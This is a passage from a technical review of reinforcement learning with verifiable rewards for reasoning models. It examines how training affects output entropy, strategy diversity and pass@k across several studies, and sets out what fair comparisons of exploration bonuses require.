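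Having several strategies can still raise pass@k. When Lee and colleagues told models which approach to use for each attempt, sets of attempts that covered more approaches solved more problems than sets of the same size that covered fewer.

### Which losses of entropy are harmless

Total entropy is ambiguous in a similar way. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu and colleagues split it by correctness, validity of reasoning, strategy and wording. Let $p$ be the probability that a trace reaches the correct answer, $v$ the share of correct traces whose reasoning is valid, and $h$ the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome. The entropy of traces is then

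$$H(Y)=h(p)+(1-p)H_{\text{wrong}}+p\Big[h(v)+(1-v)H_{\text{invalid}}+v\big(H_{\text{strategy}}+H_{\text{wording}}\big)\Big]$$

Here $H_{\text{wrong}}$ is the entropy among traces with wrong answers, and $H_{\text{invalid}}$ is the entropy among traces that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. For traces that reach the right answer by valid reasoning, $H_{\text{strategy}}$ is the entropy of the strategy, and $H_{\text{wording}}$ is the average entropy that remains once the strategy is known.

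Suppose a model is right half the time and always reasons validly when it is right. Its correct traces use two strategies equally often, which gives 1 bit of entropy, and the wording of each strategy adds 20 bits. Its wrong traces have 30 bits of entropy.

| Situation | Total entropy (bits) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.5 | |
| Accuracy rises to 90%, both strategies remain | 22.4 | −4.1 |
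| Freedom in wording falls to 10 bits | 21.5 | −5.0 |
| One strategy disappears | 26.0 | −0.5 |

Fewer errors and more uniform wording both reduce entropy a lot without removing any of the model's strategies. Discarding right answers reached by faulty reasoning is also harmless. Losing a strategy is harmful, but it barely changes total entropy.

Yu and colleagues found that wrong traces had more entropy per token than right ones at all 12 checkpoints they show. This was still true when they compared right and wrong traces for the same questions, although the difference could be chance for two checkpoints. Some of the decline in entropy during training is therefore what we would expect when a model makes fewer mistakes. They did not estimate the entropy of wording within a strategy, so we don't know how much of the decline was harmless.

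They did measure how many strategies survived training. The effective number of strategies is $e^{H_{\text{strategy}}}$, with the entropy $H_{\text{strategy}}$ in nats, so two equally common strategies give a value of 2. Retention is the trained model's effective number divided by the starting model's. Across six training objectives, none of which rewards novelty, retention ranged from 83.7% to 99.9% for the 3B model and from 85.9% to 96.2% for the 7B model.

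These percentages are less reassuring than they look. In the running example, the model solves a question by factoring in 20% of its samples and by drawing a graph in 2%, so its effective number of strategies is only 1.36. If training eliminated the graph method, retention would still be 74%. If factoring rose to 60% and the graph method fell to 1%, retention would be 80%.

Models that retained more strategies tended to have a higher pass@64, with a rank correlation of 0.81 at 3B and 1.00 at 7B. This fits the idea that having more strategies helps when a model gets many attempts, but the evidence comes from six models at 3B and five at 7B, each trained once. A training method that changes the model less might preserve both strategies and pass@64 without one causing the other. Yu and colleagues call the association exploratory.

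### Branching points and mazes

In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) study the choices a model makes partway through a solution. They collected about 20,000 correct solutions to 235 AIME questions from four strong models and cut them into steps. They then used gpt-oss-120b to merge steps with the same mathematical meaning, which gave a tree for each question that branches wherever the solutions diverge. Two of the researchers checked 100 of gpt-oss-120b's decisions and found five errors.

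They compared distilled models, trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions, with the same models after further training with RLVR. At 200 branching points, they gave each model the solution so far, sampled 128 continuations and clustered them by meaning.

| Change after RLVR | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clusters | −2.3 | −8.0 |
| Share of continuations in the largest cluster | +3.3 points | +7.0 points |
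| Entropy over clusters | −0.17 | −0.43 |

A separate test used fixed texts to measure how strongly a model preferred one of two wordings of the same step, and how strongly it preferred one of two steps with different meanings. RLVR models generally had stronger preferences than distilled ones in both cases, so the narrowing affects more than wording. In three of the four model families, the difference was larger for steps with different meanings.

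But two solutions with different next steps may still use the same strategy, because they may take the same steps in a different order. Some of the lost clusters may also have been mistakes. Mazes make it easier to distinguish lost options from removed errors, because a program can check which moves are legal. Saha and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to solve mazes, first by imitation and then with RLVR, and tested it on 500 mazes after each stage.

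| Condition | Distilled, mazes solved (%) | After RLVR, mazes solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 7.6 | 13.0 |
| Moves into walls blocked | 62.6 | 39.2 |
| A move on the shortest path blocked | 3.8 | 4.6 |

With moves into walls blocked, the distilled model finished 23 points ahead of the RLVR model. The two should have scored the same if RLVR had only taught the model to avoid walls, so RLVR had apparently also made useful legal moves less likely. In a separate test with 1,000 attempts per maze, the RLVR model's paths were concentrated on fewer squares.

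Blocking a move on the shortest path should hurt a model more if the model depends on one route. The RLVR model lost a larger share of its accuracy, 65% compared with 50% for the other model. But their final scores differ by less than one point, about the size of the uncertainties, so this result adds little evidence.

The narrower model explored fewer alternatives but was better at recovering from mistakes. In positions where the only way to the goal was to turn back, it did so with a probability of 15.4%, compared with 0.7% for the distilled model. On mathematics questions, after the researchers inserted an irrelevant step from another problem, RLVR models still reached the right answer 4 to 29 points more often than distilled ones.

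Saha and colleagues did not test exploration bonuses, but their maze test would be well suited to evaluating them. If a bonus preserves useful options, the model should be more accurate than one trained with plain RLVR when moves into walls are blocked, but if it preserves only errors, blocking those moves would remove the model's apparent variety.

### More methods at the cost of accuracy

*ROAM-GRPO* tries to teach alternative strategies directly. When all eight solutions to a question are correct, the trainer gives the model the start of one as "Method 1" and has it write a "Method 2" that takes a different approach. A 9B judge removes attempts that are unsound or too similar. The model then learns to imitate the most distinctive remaining attempt and its own shortest ordinary solution.

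After 6,000 steps, a 2B model trained this way had a much lower pass@1 than one trained with GRPO, at 55.5% against 69.7% on hard MATH problems and 14.4% against 20.5% on the more difficult Omni-MATH. Their best pass@16 scores were similar, at 89.8% against 91.0% on MATH and 43.2% against 41.3% on Omni-MATH. These scores alone do not show that the model used more strategies, because spreading the same total success more evenly over questions also raises pass@16 relative to pass@1.

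The researchers therefore also counted methods. Claude Opus 5.5 sorted the correct solutions from both models, which were in two sets labelled only A and B. On MATH, the ROAM-GRPO model used 0.25 more correct methods per problem than the GRPO model. On Omni-MATH, a version that began with 5,000 steps of ordinary GRPO used 0.10 more.

The judge received different numbers of correct solutions from the models. On MATH, this probably understates the difference, since the less accurate ROAM-GRPO model had fewer correct solutions in which a second method could appear. The judge was not used in training, which guards against the problem that Lee and colleagues found. Including wrong solutions increased the differences to 0.84 and 0.65 methods, so much of the added variety was in failed attempts.

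The version that began with GRPO also had the highest pass@16 on Omni-MATH, at 46.0%. It solved 38 problems that GRPO missed and missed 19 that GRPO solved. A split that uneven would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, but the researchers chose each model's best checkpoint using these same problems, and the score fluctuated in later checkpoints.

The change looked larger when measured with embeddings than when assessed by the judge. On MATH, the average distance between correct solutions was 0.09 to 0.14 with ROAM-GRPO, roughly twice the 0.05 to 0.07 with GRPO. The researchers warn that such distances often reflect style, and they criticize DRA-GRPO's examples for the same reason. They had instructed their own embedding model to ignore tone, wording and notation, yet it still placed the similarly phrased GRPO solutions mentioned earlier in a tight cluster.

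Part of the difficulty is that correct solutions to the same problem share so much text. Lee and colleagues found a median word overlap of 61%, and embeddings and word-based measures were much worse at distinguishing approaches when the overlap was high. These measures could usually separate a set with one approach from a set with two, but they often failed to detect a third or fourth. *QUATRO* (2026) proposes UCC@k, which counts clusters of correct solutions and so excludes errors. But it clusters solutions by text similarity, so rewording could still raise the score.

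### Two bonuses in one setup

Most bonuses come from separate papers that use different models and data, so their scores are hard to compare. *Guided-RLVR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them under the same conditions: Cheng and colleagues' method, which adds entropy to the advantage, and RepExp, which rewards unusual hidden states. The paper compared both with its own method, in which a small network makes words such as "However" or "Wait" more likely at the ends of sentences where the model is uncertain.

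The next table gives the results with GRPO. MATH scores are listed as pass@1 then pass@16, and AIME 2024 scores as pass@1 then pass@128, all in percent. The average covers ten scores from five benchmarks, one of which tests programming.

| Model and training | MATH | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 62.1 / 79.4 | 11.2 / 46.7 | 56.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, entropy in the advantage | 64.5 / 78.8 | 8.0 / 46.7 | 55.6 |
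| Qwen2.5-7B, RepExp | 64.9 / 78.0 | 10.9 / 50.0 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Guided-RLVR | 65.6 / 80.6 | 12.1 / 53.3 | 58.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 65.0 / 78.2 | 15.9 / 63.3 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, entropy in the advantage | 63.8 / 77.4 | 26.0 / 73.3 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, RepExp | 61.0 / 74.6 | 37.3 / 80.0 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Guided-RLVR | 66.3 / 78.6 | 41.2 / 83.3 | 72.6 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, neither bonus changed the average by more than about a point. Both raised pass@1 on MATH but slightly lowered pass@16, the opposite of what we would expect from methods meant to preserve variety. RepExp's lead in pass@128 on AIME 2024 was one question out of 30.

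On Qwen3-4B, the bonuses raised the average by 5.7 and 9.2 points, and almost all of the gain came from the competition problems. RepExp more than doubled pass@1 on AIME 2024. Plain GRPO may have made this model worse at such problems, in which case the bonuses mostly prevented harm. The comparison omits the starting model's scores, which would help settle this.

Yang and colleagues also measured variety in wording and equations on MATH, using the Qwen2.5-7B models. Both bonuses scored below plain GRPO at every sample size from 8 to 128, while Guided-RLVR scored above it. Rewarding entropy or unusual hidden states therefore does not necessarily make a model's outputs more varied, even in wording and equations. Because these are surface measures, they do not show that models trained with the bonuses lost strategies.

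The setup also favoured the new method. Yang and colleagues tried three strengths for its extra reward, but took the strengths of the two older bonuses from those bonuses' official code. They also gave their small network extra training on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. Without that training, Guided-RLVR's pass@16 on MATH was 79.6%, almost the same as GRPO's 79.4%.

### What a fair comparison needs

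Comparing how many strategies models use requires the same number of correct solutions from each. Suppose two models each use factoring in ten of every eleven correct solutions, on average, and a graph in the rest, but one has 4 correct solutions to a question and the other has 16. The graph method will appear among the 4 about 32% of the time and among the 16 about 78% of the time. The more accurate model will seem to use more strategies, an average of 1.8 rather than 1.3, even though both use the two methods in the same proportions.

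Fu and colleagues avoided this by drawing eight correct solutions from each model, and Lee and colleagues by drawing 16. But such tests cover only questions that every model solves often, where a second strategy is least needed. For harder questions, researchers could draw just two correct solutions from each model and report how often the two solutions use different strategies. In the example, that would be 17% of the time for both models.

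Whoever labels the strategies should not know which model wrote which solution, and a judge used for labelling should not also supply the training reward. Even then, strategy is harder to label than correctness. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), human coders checked labels on which two AI coders had already agreed. The human coders agreed with 99.6% of the labels for whether a strategy was valid, but only 84.7% of the labels identifying the strategy. Confirming a difference of 0.1 methods per problem, like the one for ROAM-GRPO on Omni-MATH, therefore requires many problems and preferably a second judge.

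Several training seeds are necessary because many reported gains from bonuses are small. Rath and colleagues calculated that their comparison could have missed a real difference of two to three points in pass@8 or pass@32, about the size of many of those gains.

The baselines, including their learning rates, also need as much tuning as the new method, as the F-GRPO experiments showed. The comparison should include the starting model too. On 100 hard MATH problems, Rath and colleagues found that GRPO had a higher pass@1 than fine-tuning on short solutions, but the starting model scored slightly above both, so GRPO had reduced pass@1 by less than fine-tuning had.
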